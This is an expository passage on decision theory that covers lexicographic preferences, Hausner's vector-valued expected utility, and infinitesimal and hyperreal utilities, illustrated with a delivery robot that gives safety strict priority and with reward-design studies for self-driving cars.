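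### The exchange rate in a finite penalty

Designers who want a robot to avoid harm usually give harm a large negative score. Let u(H) = −1,000,000, u(B) = 9 and u(A) = 10. A lottery's expected utility is then

9 + a − 1,000,009h.

The formula has the right signs, since more chance of A raises the score and more chance of H lowers it. It also ranks equally risky lotteries correctly. But it allows enough of a to make up for an increase in h. The robot is indifferent between nine parcels for certain and a gamble on the tenth when the chance of harm is

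h = (u(A) − u(B)) / (u(A) − u(H)) = 1/1,000,010,

or about one in a million. It takes the fast route, with its one-in-a-billion risk, because that route averages about 9.999 against 9 for the slow one. If a fleet of robots ran about a million rounds at the break-even risk, it would deliver about a million extra parcels and hurt one person on average.

With a penalty of a trillion, the robot refuses the one-in-a-billion risk but still accepts a risk of one in ten trillion. A larger penalty makes the acceptable risk smaller, but no finite penalty reduces it to zero. With finite scores, the formula gives zero only if u(A) equals u(B), which makes the robot indifferent to the tenth parcel. Every finite penalty therefore sets an exchange rate between harm and deliveries. A large enough finite penalty may still produce the right behaviour in a particular environment, because the very small risks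 on which the two rankings differ may never arise there.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used the same formula to examine which risks reward functions from self-driving research accept. They compared three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Of the nine reward functions for which they could calculate the totals, seven scored the crash above staying parked. Those seven have no break-even point, because they favour driving even when a crash is certain. For the other two, the researchers calculated how many kilometres per collision would make driving exactly as good as not driving. Even the strictest of the nine would accept a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. One of the nine came from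 work on a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

Knox and colleagues think a reward function should trade off the things people care about, so they do not ask for strict priority. They object to the rates at which these functions make the trade-offs. They also consider a reason to keep the penalty low: a car that drives badly because it has just started learning might learn never to move. They suggest starting training with a smaller penalty and gradually raising it to its true value, so that the need to learn does not determine the final exchange rate.

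Shakerinava and colleagues consider a robot whose target lies beyond an unsafe region. A planner that minimises path length plus a penalty proportional to the distance travelled inside the region may send the robot through it, because that path is shorter. The robot goes around if the planner minimises unsafe distance first and path length second.

### Two senses of continuity

Continuity concerns small changes in quantities when preferences are over goods, and changes in probabilities, with the outcomes fixed, when preferences are over lotteries. The two meanings are easy to confuse because the probabilities in a lottery are a list of numbers, like the quantities in a bundle of goods.

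Lexicographic preferences over continuous goods violate the first kind of continuity, but only where options tie on some criterion. They satisfy a weaker condition, mild continuity, which Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021) use in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*. It requires small changes to preserve a strict ranking only when the two options differ in every attribute. If one round keeps the robot 2.1 metres from pedestrians, another keeps it 2 metres away, and their battery charges also differ, the first round still ranks higher after slight changes to all four numbers.

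A preference can be continuous over sure outcomes and still violate the continuity axiom for lotteries. In *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson discusses people who want as much lifetime income as possible when there is no risk. Their ranking of sure incomes is continuous, and income itself is a utility function for it. But they may refuse to exchange a very high income for a gamble that adds one dollar a year and carries some chance of no income at all. If they refuse for every positive probability of no income, they violate the axiom.

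Conversely, the rope buyer who can use only whole metres has a discontinuous preference over lengths, but their preference over lotteries satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if they maximise the expected number of whole metres. For example, they are indifferent between 1 metre for certain and an even chance of 2 metres or nothing.

The rope buyer's valuation jumps only at whole numbers of metres, so there are countably many jumps and a utility function can represent them all. By contrast, a single failure of the continuity axiom, combined with independence, produces uncountably many jumps. The gap between A and B recurs between M(h) and L(h) at every chance of harm below 1, and each of these gaps requires its own interval of real numbers.

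## Hausner's theorem: expected utility with ordered vectors

Expected utility survives the loss of continuity if utilities may be vectors instead of single numbers. Melvin Hausner worked this out for the RAND Corporation in 1952 and published it in 1954. His theorem keeps completeness, transitivity and independence and drops continuity. When the set of outcomes is finite, preferences satisfy these three axioms if and only if some assignment of vectors u(o) = (u₁(o), …, u_d(o)) to the outcomes gives

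L ≿ M exactly when Σ L(o) u(o) ≥ Σ M(o) u(o),

where the averages are taken entry by entry and the inequality is lexicographic. If continuity also holds, one entry is enough, and the result is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had briefly considered lexicographic utility themselves, according to Pedersen and Alexander (2025), in *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*.

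For the delivery robot, the vectors (0, 0), (1, 9) and (1, 10) can represent H, B and A respectively. The slow route yields B for certain, so its average is (1, 9). The fast route's average is (0.999999999, 9.99999999). The slow route ranks higher because its first entry is larger, regardless of the second entries.

The easy direction of the theorem is that comparing average vectors lexicographically always satisfies independence. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery multiplies the gap between their average vectors by a positive number, which doesn't change the position or sign of the gap's first non-zero entry. The harder direction is to find the vectors from the preferences alone.

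### From lotteries to an ordered vector space

Hausner's construction treats lotteries as points in space. A lottery over the robot's three outcomes is a list of probabilities (h, b, a) for H, B and A. Because the probabilities add up to 1, these lists fill a triangle whose corners are the sure outcomes. Lotteries over n outcomes fill a similar shape with n − 1 dimensions. Hausner's construction also covers anything else that can be mixed in given proportions, as long as the mixing obeys a few simple rules. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) uses his result that every such system fits inside a vector space, where mixing becomes weighted averaging.

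Subtracting one lottery from another, entry by entry, gives a difference. A − B is (0, −1, 1), which describes moving probability from nine parcels to ten. Under independence, the preference between two lotteries depends only on the direction of their difference. To see why, suppose that L − M is λ times L′ − M′ for some positive λ. Rearranging gives

L + λM′ = M + λL′.

Dividing both sides by 1 + λ turns each into a lottery, so mixing L with M′ produces the same lottery as mixing M with L′ in the same proportions. If L ≿ M, then by independence this lottery is at least as good as the corresponding mixture of M with M′. Since the lottery is also a mixture of M with L′, we can cancel M by applying independence again, which gives L′ ≿ M′.

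We can therefore call a difference favourable, unfavourable or neutral without saying which lotteries it came from. Any list of numbers that adds up to zero is a multiple of some difference between lotteries, so each such list is also favourable, unfavourable or neutral. The sum of two favourable differences is favourable, and so is any positive multiple of one. We write v > w when v − w is favourable. Adding the same vector to both sides, or multiplying both by the same positive number, preserves this order. A vector space with such an order is called an ordered vector space, and finding utilities for the lotteries amounts to finding coordinates for this space.

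### One coordinate for each size of difference

A favourable difference w is infinitely smaller than another, v, if nw < v for every whole number n. In the robot example, the gain of the tenth parcel, w = A − B, is infinitely smaller than the gain from avoiding an injury, v = B − H, because getting the tenth parcel for certain is worth less than reducing the chance of injury by 1/n (w < v/n), however large n is. Two favourable differences belong to the same Archimedean class if neither is infinitely smaller than the other, so that some multiple of each exceeds the other. Continuity amounts to requiring at most one class.

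With finitely many outcomes, the coordinates come from repeated measurement:

1. Choose a favourable difference e₁ from the highest class as the unit.
2. For any difference v, find the number c₁ that separates the multiples of e₁ below v from those above it. This is the first coordinate of v.
3. The remainder v − c₁e₁ lies between −εe₁ and εe₁ for every positive ε, so it is either neutral or infinitely smaller than e₁. Choose a new unit e₂ from the highest class that occurs among such remainders, and measure the remainder in the same way.
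4. Continue until only neutral remainders are left.

The process ends because the remainders at each stage fill a space with one dimension fewer than before. A difference is favourable exactly when its first non-zero coordinate is positive.

The robot's units can be e₁ = B − H and e₂ = A − B. If L has chances h and a of H and A, and M has chances h′ and a′, then

L − M = (h′ − h)(B − H) + (a − a′)(A − B).

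The first coordinate is the reduction in the chance of harm, and the second is the increase in the chance of ten parcels. Each outcome's difference from H gives the utilities (0, 0) for H, (1, 0) for B and (1, 1) for A. These utilities give the same ranking of lotteries as (0, 0), (1, 9) and (1, 10).

With infinitely many outcomes there may be no highest class to start from, and the process may never end. Hausner and Wendel (1952) handle the general case in *Ordered vector spaces*. They prove that every ordered vector space without neutral differences fits inside a space of vectors with one real coordinate for each Archimedean class, where two vectors are ranked by the most important coordinate on which they differ. To guarantee that such a coordinate exists, the non-zero coordinates of each vector must be well-ordered, like the functions in Chipman's lists. The proof, as Pedersen and Alexander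 describe it, assigns coordinates on a small part of the space, extends them one new vector at a time, and then uses Zorn's lemma, a form of the axiom of choice, to reach the whole space. The lemma guarantees that suitable coordinates exist but doesn't give a way to compute them.

For finitely many outcomes, Blume and colleagues sketch a geometric proof that avoids the classes. The favourable differences form a convex cone that does not contain zero. Some plane through zero, or hyperplane in higher dimensions, therefore has no favourable differences on one side and at least one on the other. The equation of this plane gives each outcome its first utility. Differences that lie in the plane are still undecided, so the argument repeats there with one dimension fewer. In the robot's case, the dividing "plane" is the line through zero in the direction A − B. The chance of harm falls on one side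 of the line, rises on the other and stays the same along it. Moving along the line towards A is favourable. If the preferences were continuous, every difference on the line would be neutral, and a single utility would be enough.

### An example with four outcomes and three levels

Suppose the operator also wants to protect the robot. Avoiding injury still has strict priority over everything else, and keeping the robot intact now has strict priority over deliveries. There are four outcomes:

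- H: someone is hurt.
- D: nobody is hurt, but the robot is wrecked.
- B: nobody is hurt, the robot is intact, and it delivers nine parcels.
- A: the same as B, but with ten parcels.

The units B − D and A − B are now the second and third, and D − H is the first. Measured from H, the utilities are (0, 0, 0) for H, (1, 0, 0) for D, (1, 1, 0) for B and (1, 1, 1) for A. Consider a northern route with a 1% chance of H, a 4% chance of D, a 35% chance of B and a 60% chance of A. Its average utility is

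0.01(0, 0, 0) + 0.04(1, 0, 0) + 0.35(1, 1, 0) + 0.60(1, 1, 1) = (0.99, 0.95, 0.60).

The table compares it with two other routes.

| Route | H | D | B | A | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 1% | 4% | 35% | 60% | (0.99, 0.95, 0.60) |
| Southern | 1% | 5% | 4% | 90% | (0.99, 0.94, 0.90) |
| River | 0.9% | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | (0.991, 0, 0) |

The northern and southern routes tie on the first entry. The northern route wins on the second, so the southern route's much better chance of a tenth parcel does not affect the ranking. If the southern route wrecked the robot only 4% of the time and delivered nine parcels 5% of the time, its average would be (0.99, 0.95, 0.90), and it would win on the third entry. The operator prefers the river route to both because its chance of injury is a tenth of a percentage point lower, even though it almost always wrecks the robot and never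 delivers a parcel.

Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, obtains vectors of this kind directly from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. He considers a ladder of outcomes x₁, x₂, …, x_n, in which any chance of a higher rung outweighs everything available below it. Below the ladder, preferences are continuous and have an ordinary utility function U₀. Each rung then adds an entry at the front. If a lottery gives x_k with probability p and otherwise leads to a lottery y over lower outcomes, its utility is

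U_k = (p, (1 − p) U_{k−1}(y)).

In Herzberg's example, a commander would risk nearly everything to win a war and would risk all supplies to conserve manpower. Suppose a plan has a 2% chance of victory, a 30% chance of saving only the troops, a 50% chance of saving only the supplies, and an 18% chance of saving nothing. If U₀ is 1 for saving the supplies and 0 for saving nothing, the formula gives (0.02, 0.30, 0.50). A plan with a 3% chance of victory and a 97% chance of saving nothing scores (0.03, 0, 0), so the commander prefers it.

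### How far the preferences fix the vectors

A real-valued expected utility is unique up to a choice of unit and zero point. Vectors allow more freedom. Suppose that every entry of u decides at least one comparison, so that none is redundant. Then the other vectors of this kind that represent the same preferences are exactly those of the form Au + b, where b is any fixed vector and A is a lower-triangular matrix with positive numbers on its diagonal. With three entries, this means

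u₁′ = a₁₁u₁ + b₁
u₂′ = a₂₁u₁ + a₂₂u₂ + b₂
u₃′ = a₃₁u₁ + a₃₂u₂ + a₃₃u₃ + b₃,

where a₁₁, a₂₂ and a₃₃ are positive and the other numbers can have either sign.

So we can add any positive or negative multiple of a higher criterion to a lower one without changing any choice. The lower entry matters only when the higher entries tie, and the added amounts are then equal for both lotteries. For example, the robot's utilities are (0, 0) for H, (1, 9) for B and (1, 10) for A. If we subtract a million times the first entry from the second, H keeps (0, 0), while B gets (1, −999,991) and A gets (1, −999,990). An injury now has by far the highest second entry, but the operator's preferences are the same as before.

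Adding even a small multiple of a lower criterion to a higher one changes choices. If we add a thousandth of the second entry to the first, the first entries become 0 for H, 1.009 for B and 1.010 for A. The operator would then accept any chance of injury below 1 in 1,010 to get the tenth parcel. The first criterion loses its strict priority because the two now trade off at a fixed rate, as they do with a finite penalty.

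This freedom limits what the lower entries can mean. The first entry is as well defined as an ordinary utility, as *VNM expected utility theory* also notes. In the second entry, only the gaps between outcomes that tie on the first entry are meaningful. If the robot could also deliver eight parcels safely, the preferences would determine how the gap between eight and nine compares with the gap between nine and ten. But they don't determine how many parcels an injury is worth. Blume and colleagues give Chipman's investor the utility (0, −1) for ruin and (1, i) for the i-th outcome when it is a positive level of wealth, but the −1 could be any other number. The same triangular matrices replace discount factors when preferences extend over time.

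Adjusting a lower criterion can also put a rule that looks nonlinear into linear form. Nakamura (2000), in *Lexicographic Quasilinear Utility*, gives the example of an investor who prefers the gamble with the higher average return and breaks ties by choosing the smaller variance. Variance depends on the mean of the whole gamble, so it is not an average of scores for the separate outcomes. But it equals the average of x² minus the square of the mean, and the second term is the same for gambles that tie on the mean. The investor can therefore give each return x the utility (x, −x²) and compare averages. For example, 50 for certain scores (50, −2,500) and an even chance of 0 or 100 scores (50, −5,000), so the investor prefers the certain 50.

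### Fishburn's derivation from preference intervals

Peter Fishburn's *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (1971) derives the vectors from intervals of preference. If X ≻ Y, the interval between them contains every lottery Z with X ≿ Z ≿ Y. Each Z in the interval has a cutoff chance of X, above which mixtures of X and Y are better than Z and below which they are worse. This cutoff is a provisional utility for Z. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof uses the same measurement but also assumes that the mixture at the cutoff is exactly as good as Z.

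Following Fishburn's later treatment, Nakamura shows that these cutoffs are linear in the probabilities and never reverse a preference, though they can give two lotteries the same number when one is better than the other. In the robot's original example, the interval between H and A contains every lottery. The cutoff for B is 1, because every mixture of A and H with some chance of harm is worse than B. The cutoff for A is also 1, so the provisional utility on this interval is just the chance of avoiding harm. The interval between B and A contains only harmless lotteries, and the provisional utility on it is the chance of the tenth parcel.

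Fishburn showed that all but one of Hausner's axioms are enough to sort preference intervals into equivalence classes, and that these classes account for the hierarchy of criteria. The robot has two classes, one for intervals whose endpoints differ in the chance of harm and one for those whose endpoints differ only in the chance of the tenth parcel. Adding Hausner's remaining axiom gives his full theorem. Fishburn's approach shows more directly where the levels come from, since an operator could in principle discover them by asking which mixtures are better than which lotteries.

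### How many entries the vectors need

Blume and colleagues note that with n outcomes, the vectors never need more than n − 1 entries. The differences between lotteries fill a space of n − 1 dimensions, and each entry uses up at least one of them. The example with an injury, a wrecked robot and two numbers of parcels reaches this limit, with three entries for four outcomes. Many preferences need far fewer. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that two entries are enough for any number of outcomes if the preferences satisfy Safety First for one unsafe outcome and are continuous over the safe ones. The unsafe outcome gets (−1, 0), and each safe outcome gets (0, u), where u is its ordinary utility.

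Infinitely many outcomes may require infinitely many entries. For example, an operator might ignore injuries and value any chance of one more parcel above everything that fewer parcels can offer. To compare two lotteries, each with finitely many possible outcomes, this operator finds the largest number of parcels whose probability differs between them and prefers the lottery that makes that number more likely. The ranking is complete and transitive and satisfies independence. But the step from nine parcels to ten is infinitely larger than the step from eight to nine, and every further step is infinitely larger than the one before it.

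No vector with finitely many entries can represent this ranking. If two favourable steps first appear in the same entry, some multiple of each exceeds the other, so d entries can separate at most d sizes of step. There cannot even be a most important entry. If the first entry were a real-valued linear utility that gave some step a positive value, the next step up would need a value greater than every real number, because it is worth more than every multiple of the step below. The Hausner–Wendel theorem still applies, because it does not require a most important entry. Any two of these lotteries differ at only finitely many numbers of parcels, so they can be compared at the largest such number.

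McCarthy and colleagues show how to build an ordered vector space with one level of priority for each member of any ordered set. If the set is the rational numbers, there is another level between any two levels.

Some recent statements of Hausner's theorem overlook this. Shakerinava and colleagues claim a finite number of entries without requiring the set of outcomes to be finite. They then apply the theorem to sequences of events, of which there are infinitely many. The fanatical operator is a counterexample to both steps. Suppose the only event is a parcel delivery, so the outcomes are sequences of zero, one, two or more deliveries. Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of memorylessness, which says that past events do not affect preferences about what follows. The fanatical operator satisfies it, since one earlier delivery raises every total by one and leaves the ranking unchanged. These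 general theorems need a further assumption to guarantee a finite number of entries. The theorem with two entries for a single unsafe outcome does not have this problem.

Fishburn used an additional axiom to limit the hierarchy to finitely many levels. Nakamura objects that this axiom is not stated directly in terms of preferences, and proposes one that is. Under Nakamura's axiom, if each of the first n − 1 gaps in a descending chain of lotteries X₁ ≻ X₂ ≻ X₃ ≻ … is infinitely larger than the next, the n-th gap cannot be. Together with Hausner's other assumptions, this is necessary and sufficient for a utility with at most n entries. When n is 1, no gap in preference can be infinitely larger than the next, which is a form of continuity. When n is 2, the axiom allows one strict priority but none within the lower level.

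### Lotteries with infinitely many outcomes

So far, each lottery has had finitely many possible outcomes, even when the set of outcomes was infinite. If a lottery can spread its probability over an infinite list of outcomes, ordinary independence is too weak, because it covers mixtures of only finitely many lotteries. Russell studies a stronger principle, countable independence. Suppose that each lottery Lᵢ in an infinite list L₁, L₂, L₃, … is at least as good as the corresponding Mᵢ. Then a mixture of the Ls must be at least as good as the mixture of the Ms with the same probabilities, and strictly better if any Lᵢ with positive probability is strictly better than Mᵢ.

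Russell supports the principle by extending an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. A businessman finds that he would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrat would. He concludes that he should buy it without waiting for the result. The same reasoning seems just as good for a question with infinitely many possible answers.

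Countable independence rules out any lottery that is better than each of its own prizes. If there were one, we could replace every prize with a ticket for the lottery itself. Each replacement would be an improvement, so the new lottery would be better than the original. But a lottery whose every prize is a ticket for the original is just the original. The St. Petersburg lottery, which pays 2 units of utility with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, 8 with probability ⅛ and so on, is better than each of its prizes, because its expected utility is infinite and every prize is finite. Countable independence therefore excludes unbounded real-valued utilities.

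It also excludes the fanatical operator's preferences. For any number of parcels, a lottery that yields n parcels with probability 1/2ⁿ has some chance of yielding more, so this operator would prefer the lottery to each of its prizes. More generally, there can be no endless sequence of prizes in which each is infinitely better than the one before.

An endless sequence in the other direction, with each prize less important than the one before, is allowed. Suppose there are prizes Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, … and a blank ticket, and any chance of Y₁ outweighs all the later prizes, any chance of Y₂ outweighs all those after it, and so on. The utility of a lottery is the infinite sequence of its chances of Y₁, Y₂, Y₃, …, compared lexicographically. These preferences satisfy countable independence, and no finite number of entries is enough to represent them.

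Russell proves that this case is typical. Preferences over these lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity and countable independence exactly when they have a linear lexicographic utility whose entries all lie between −1 and 1 and form a well-ordered sequence. The sequence may be transfinite, as in Chipman's theorem, and only the size of the set of outcomes limits its length. The whole hierarchy therefore has a most important level, which Hausner's theorem alone does not guarantee. The proof repeatedly splits off one real coordinate for the largest remaining differences, then moves on to the infinitely smaller ones.

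Russell uses the theorem to separate two problems that people often treat as one. Countable independence solves the St. Petersburg problem but still allows some outcomes to be infinitely better than others, such as salvation in Pascal's wager. Giving up continuity does not solve the St. Petersburg problem, because utilities can still be unbounded within a single level of the hierarchy.

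## Utilities with infinite and infinitesimal numbers

One number can carry a strict priority if it does not have to be real. Let ε be an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every positive real number, and give each point of the lexicographic plane the utility

u(x, y) = x + εy.

Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, proves that this formula represents the order. If x > x′, then x − x′ is a positive real number, which is larger than any infinitesimal such as ε(y′ − y). If x = x′, the two utilities differ by ε(y − y′), which has the same sign as y − y′. Suppose again that x is the distance the robot keeps from pedestrians and y its remaining charge. The rounds (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2.01, 0) then have utilities 2, 2 + ε and 2.01. Raising the charge in the first round to a million gives a utility of 2 + 1,000,000ε, which is still below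 2.01. A third criterion z adds a term ε²z, and further criteria add higher powers of ε.

Debreu's proof fails for these utilities at the step where we pick a rational number from each interval. The interval for x runs from x to x + ε, and no rational number lies strictly between them, because it would exceed x by a positive real number smaller than the infinitesimal ε.

The same numbers work for lotteries. Let the robot's three outcomes score −1/ε for H, 9 for B and 10 for A. Since 1/ε is greater than every real number, any real chance of harm costs infinitely many parcels, and if two lotteries carry the same chance of harm, the infinite terms cancel and the parcels decide. The formula for the break-even chance of harm, which gave about one in a million for a penalty of a million, now gives

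h = (10 − 9) / (10 + 1/ε) = ε / (1 + 10ε).

This is positive but infinitesimal, so the robot never takes a real risk of injury for the tenth parcel.

The operator needs infinite numbers, such as 1/ε, that can be halved, added and compared like finite ones. The ordinary symbol ∞ would not work here, because a 1% chance of −∞ and a 2% chance of −∞ both have an expected utility of −∞, so the operator would be indifferent between them.

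### Hyperreal numbers

The best-known system of this kind is the hyperreal numbers, which Abraham Robinson introduced in the 1960s. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, explains how to build them from infinite sequences of real numbers. The real number 5 becomes the sequence 5, 5, 5, …. The sequence 1, 2, 3, … is an infinite number, ω, and 1, ½, ⅓, … is the infinitesimal 1/ω. Arithmetic works position by position, so ω times 1/ω is 1, 1, 1, …, which is 1. Changing finitely many entries does not change the number. So 1/ω is less than 0.001, because its entries are all less than 0.001 from the 1,001st onwards.

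A score of −ω for H is therefore a sequence of ever larger finite penalties, −1, −2, −3, …. We compare two lotteries under each penalty and keep the result that holds from some point on. For example, the slow route beats the fast one, with its one-in-a-billion risk, under every penalty above 999,999,990. Any pair of lotteries is ranked correctly once the penalty is large enough, but no finite penalty is large enough for every pair.

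The sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, … never settles down, so we have to decide which positions count. The construction declares some sets of positions "large" and treats two sequences as the same number if they agree on a large set. Any set that lacks only finitely many positions is large, and so is any set that contains a large set. The overlap of two large sets is also large, and exactly one of any set and its complement is large. Such a collection of large sets is called a free ultrafilter. It makes any two hyperreals comparable, and it ensures that every first-order statement that is true of the real numbers (one that speaks of all or some numbers, but not of all or some sets of numbers) also holds for the hyperreals. Proving that a free ultrafilter exists requires the axiom of choice, and nobody can write one down explicitly.

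In *Non-Archimedean Subjective Probabilities in Decision Theory and Games*, Hammond (1997) considers the hyperreals too rich and too hard to interpret for decision theory. For instance, if we sort the positions by their last six digits, exactly one of the million resulting groups is large, so the value of a hyperreal can depend on only one position in every million.

One could instead treat two sequences as equal only if they agree from some point on. Rizza notes that this simpler system, due to James Henle, does not require the axiom of choice and still contains infinitesimals, so x + εy works there too. But some of its numbers cannot be compared, such as 0, 1, 0, 1, … and ½, ½, ½, …, and the product of two non-zero numbers can be zero.

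### Smaller and larger systems

Hammond prefers the smallest system that does the job. If probabilities may be infinitesimal, one has to add them, multiply them to work out compound lotteries, and divide them to update on evidence. This calls for an ordered field, a number system with the usual four operations and a compatible order. The smallest ordered field that contains the real numbers and an infinitesimal ε is called ℝ(ε). Its members are fractions such as

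(3ε − 1,000ε²) / (1 + ε),

with polynomials in ε above and below the line. A fraction is positive if it is positive for every small enough positive real value of ε. Here 3ε outweighs 1,000ε² once ε is below 0.003, so the fraction is positive. In general, the lowest power of ε with a non-zero coefficient decides, and the order is lexicographic.

Hammond then extends ℝ(ε) to include infinite power series, such as 1 + ε + ε⁴ + ε⁹ + …, much as the real numbers extend the rationals to include endless decimals. A series must have a first term, which determines its sign. If that term has a negative power, the series is infinite in size. Other versions allow fractional powers, which adds orders of magnitude between 1 and ε, such as √ε.

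The surreal numbers, which John Conway described in the 1970s, are at the other extreme. They include all the real numbers and all of Cantor's infinite ordinals. Each surreal number is a pair of sets of earlier numbers, {L | R}, and is greater than everything in L and less than everything in R. If both sets are empty, the number is 0. Similarly, {0 | } is 1, { | 0} is −1, {0, 1, 2, 3, … | } is ω, and {0 | 1, ½, ¼, …} is 1/ω.

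In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) prove a version of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem for surreal utilities. They keep the continuity axiom but let the break-even probability be surreal. Their main application is Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of an infinitely good afterlife justifies living religiously. Alan Hájek had objected that if salvation is worth ∞, tossing a coin to decide whether to live religiously has the same infinite expected utility as simply doing so. If salvation is instead worth ω, an infinite surreal number, the coin toss has only about half the expected utility.

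### What these numbers add to vectors

To turn a vector into a single number, one multiplies its entries by successive powers of an infinite number I and adds them up. Herzberg uses this step to derive hyperreal utilities from the classical von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, with the k-th rung of his ladder worth Iᵏ. In his military example, victory is worth I², saving the troops I and saving the supplies 1. The two plans that earlier had the vectors (0.02, 0.30, 0.50) and (0.03, 0, 0) now score

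0.02I² + 0.30I + 0.50 and 0.03I².

The second is larger, because 0.01I² exceeds 0.30I + 0.50 for any infinite I.

Infinite and infinitesimal utilities represent exactly the same preferences as vectors do when lotteries have ordinary probabilities and finitely many outcomes. Ranking lotteries by average utility in any ordered field satisfies completeness, transitivity and independence, so by Hausner's theorem some vectors give the same ranking. With infinitely many outcomes, vectors of fixed finite length are no longer enough because, as Ord points out, they cannot represent all the infinite values between 1 and ω, such as √ω and the cube root of ω, each infinitely larger or smaller than the others. The longer vectors of Hausner and Wendel, which have one coordinate for each size, can represent these values.

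Pedersen and Alexander connect the two approaches in full generality. They consider gambles whose payoffs depend on the state of the world, and they treat a preference for f over g as a willingness to exchange g for f. Preferences are incoherent if some finite set of such exchanges, in suitable amounts, adds up to no gain in any state even though one of them replaced a gamble with a strictly preferred one. They are also incoherent if the exchanges add up to a loss of a kind specified in advance, such as a loss of at least a dollar in every state. The condition generalises one by Bruno de Finetti, who also required every gamble to have a real-valued fair price. Pedersen and Alexander drop this requirement and prove that every complete, coherent preference over a family of gambles can be represented by expected utility with values in some ordered field that contains the real numbers. The family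 must include all constant payoffs and all sums and multiples of its members.

Pedersen and Alexander's proof strengthens Hahn's embedding theorem, a version of which Hausner and Wendel had proved for vector spaces. The proof turns each coordinate of Hausner and Wendel's vectors into the coefficient of a power of ε, then adds enough further powers to make multiplication possible, since εᵃ times εᵇ must equal εᵃ⁺ᵇ. The result is the smallest field that contains the original vectors and cannot be extended without adding a new order of magnitude. For a preference with two levels, like the robot operator's, it is Hammond's field of power series.

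Hausner's vectors can be added together and multiplied by real numbers, but not by one another. Elements of a field can be multiplied together, so the product of an infinitesimal probability and an infinite value can be an ordinary finite number. If the robot counts an injury as a loss of 1/ε parcels, then an ε/2 chance of injury counts as a loss of half a parcel. The robot then accepts that risk to gain the tenth parcel but refuses a risk of 2ε.

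Chen and Rubio use this in their account of belief. In their example, Blaise has a ticket for salvation that he won't sell at any price. After hearing much evidence that the ticket is fake, he would sell it but not give it away. If salvation is still worth an infinite amount to him, his remaining confidence in the ticket must be infinitesimal.

The same multiplication limits how strict a priority can be. Theresa is 60% confident in Odin and 40% in Ra, and either would reward a follower with ω. Betting on Odin is better by 0.2ω, so no finite payment from the cult of Ra would make her switch. But if her confidence in the two differed by only 1/ω, Odin's advantage would be worth one unit, and a payment of two units would win her over. Chen and Rubio admit that their theory cannot represent someone who would refuse even then. In any field, every infinite value has a reciprocal, so some infinitesimal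 probability always offsets it. A strict priority therefore holds for every real probability, but if probabilities may take any value in the field between 0 and 1, there is again a break-even mixture.

### Infinite values and infinitely small probabilities

Infinitesimal probabilities are also useful when no outcome is infinitely good or bad. In game theory, players have to consider what would happen if an opponent made a move they are certain the opponent will not make. In ordinary probability theory the move has probability zero, so the usual rule for updating beliefs would divide by zero.

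Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, use lexicographic beliefs. A person has one real-valued utility function but an ordered list of probability distributions. They compare options by expected utility under the first distribution, and use each later distribution only if all the earlier ones give a tie. In one example, a gambler's first distribution gives each face of a die a probability of 1/6, and the second gives each of its twelve edges a probability of 1/12. One bet pays v dollars if the die lands on face 1. The other pays one dollar if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. The gambler prefers the first bet for any v above 1. If v is exactly 1, the first distribution gives a tie, and the gambler prefers the second bet because only that bet pays if the die lands on an edge. No value of v makes the two bets equally good, so continuity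 fails, although all the payoffs are ordinary sums of money.

If the person regards every state as possible, a single distribution with infinitesimal probabilities can replace the list. Each face could have probability (1 − ε)/6 and each edge ε/12. The ordinary rule for updating then works without dividing by zero. Given that the die has landed on an edge, each edge has probability (ε/12)/ε, or 1/12. This distribution is unique only up to infinitesimal changes. Blume and colleagues also found that three definitions of statistical independence that are equivalent for real probabilities differ when probabilities can be infinitesimal.

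*Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* (Halpern, 2018) examines how far the equivalence between lists and infinitesimals extends. A list of two distributions μ₀ and μ₁ corresponds roughly to the single distribution μ₀ + εμ₁, where ε is infinitesimal. Halpern treats two descriptions of uncertainty as equivalent if they rank all options with real-valued payoffs the same way. By this standard, lists and infinitesimal probabilities are equivalent when there are finitely many states, but infinitesimal probabilities are strictly more general when there are infinitely many.

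Infinite differences in value and infinitesimal probabilities have opposite effects on choice. If safety has strict priority, any positive real probability of injury is decisive, however small. Suppose instead that an operator sets a finite penalty of a million parcels for an injury, and believes that on one of two roads there is an infinitesimal probability ε that a meteorite will hit someone near the robot. The expected penalty is a million times ε, which is less than any positive real fraction of a parcel, so the operator ignores the meteorite unless the two roads are otherwise equal. We therefore cannot tell from a lexicographic ranking of expected utilities alone whether a person has unusual values or unusual beliefs.

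### Arbitrary sizes and missing limits

The operator's preferences between ordinary lotteries don't determine the size of ε. The scores −1/ε, −7/ε and −1/ε² for an injury all give the same ranking. Rizza proves that the lexicographic plane has uncountably many utility functions of the form x + εy, one for each positive infinitesimal. The choice among them makes no difference while all probabilities are real, but it matters once some are infinitesimal. If the chance of harm is ε/2, the expected loss is half a parcel with a score of −1/ε, so the robot takes the risk, but infinitely many parcels with a score of −1/ε², so it refuses.

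Another drawback is that a bounded set of numbers may have no least upper bound. For example, every infinitesimal is less than 1, but the set of infinitesimals has no least upper bound. Such a bound could not be infinitesimal, because doubling it would give a larger infinitesimal, but then halving it would give a smaller upper bound. Every ordered field with infinitesimals has this drawback, because an ordered field in which every bounded set has a least upper bound is a copy of the real numbers.

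Proofs in utility theory often find a break-even probability as a least upper bound. In the field of power series, Hammond has to find it one coefficient at a time and needs an extra continuity axiom to guarantee that each next coefficient exists. For the robot with a score of −1/ε for an injury, the process would produce

ε/(1 + 10ε) = ε − 10ε² + 100ε³ − …

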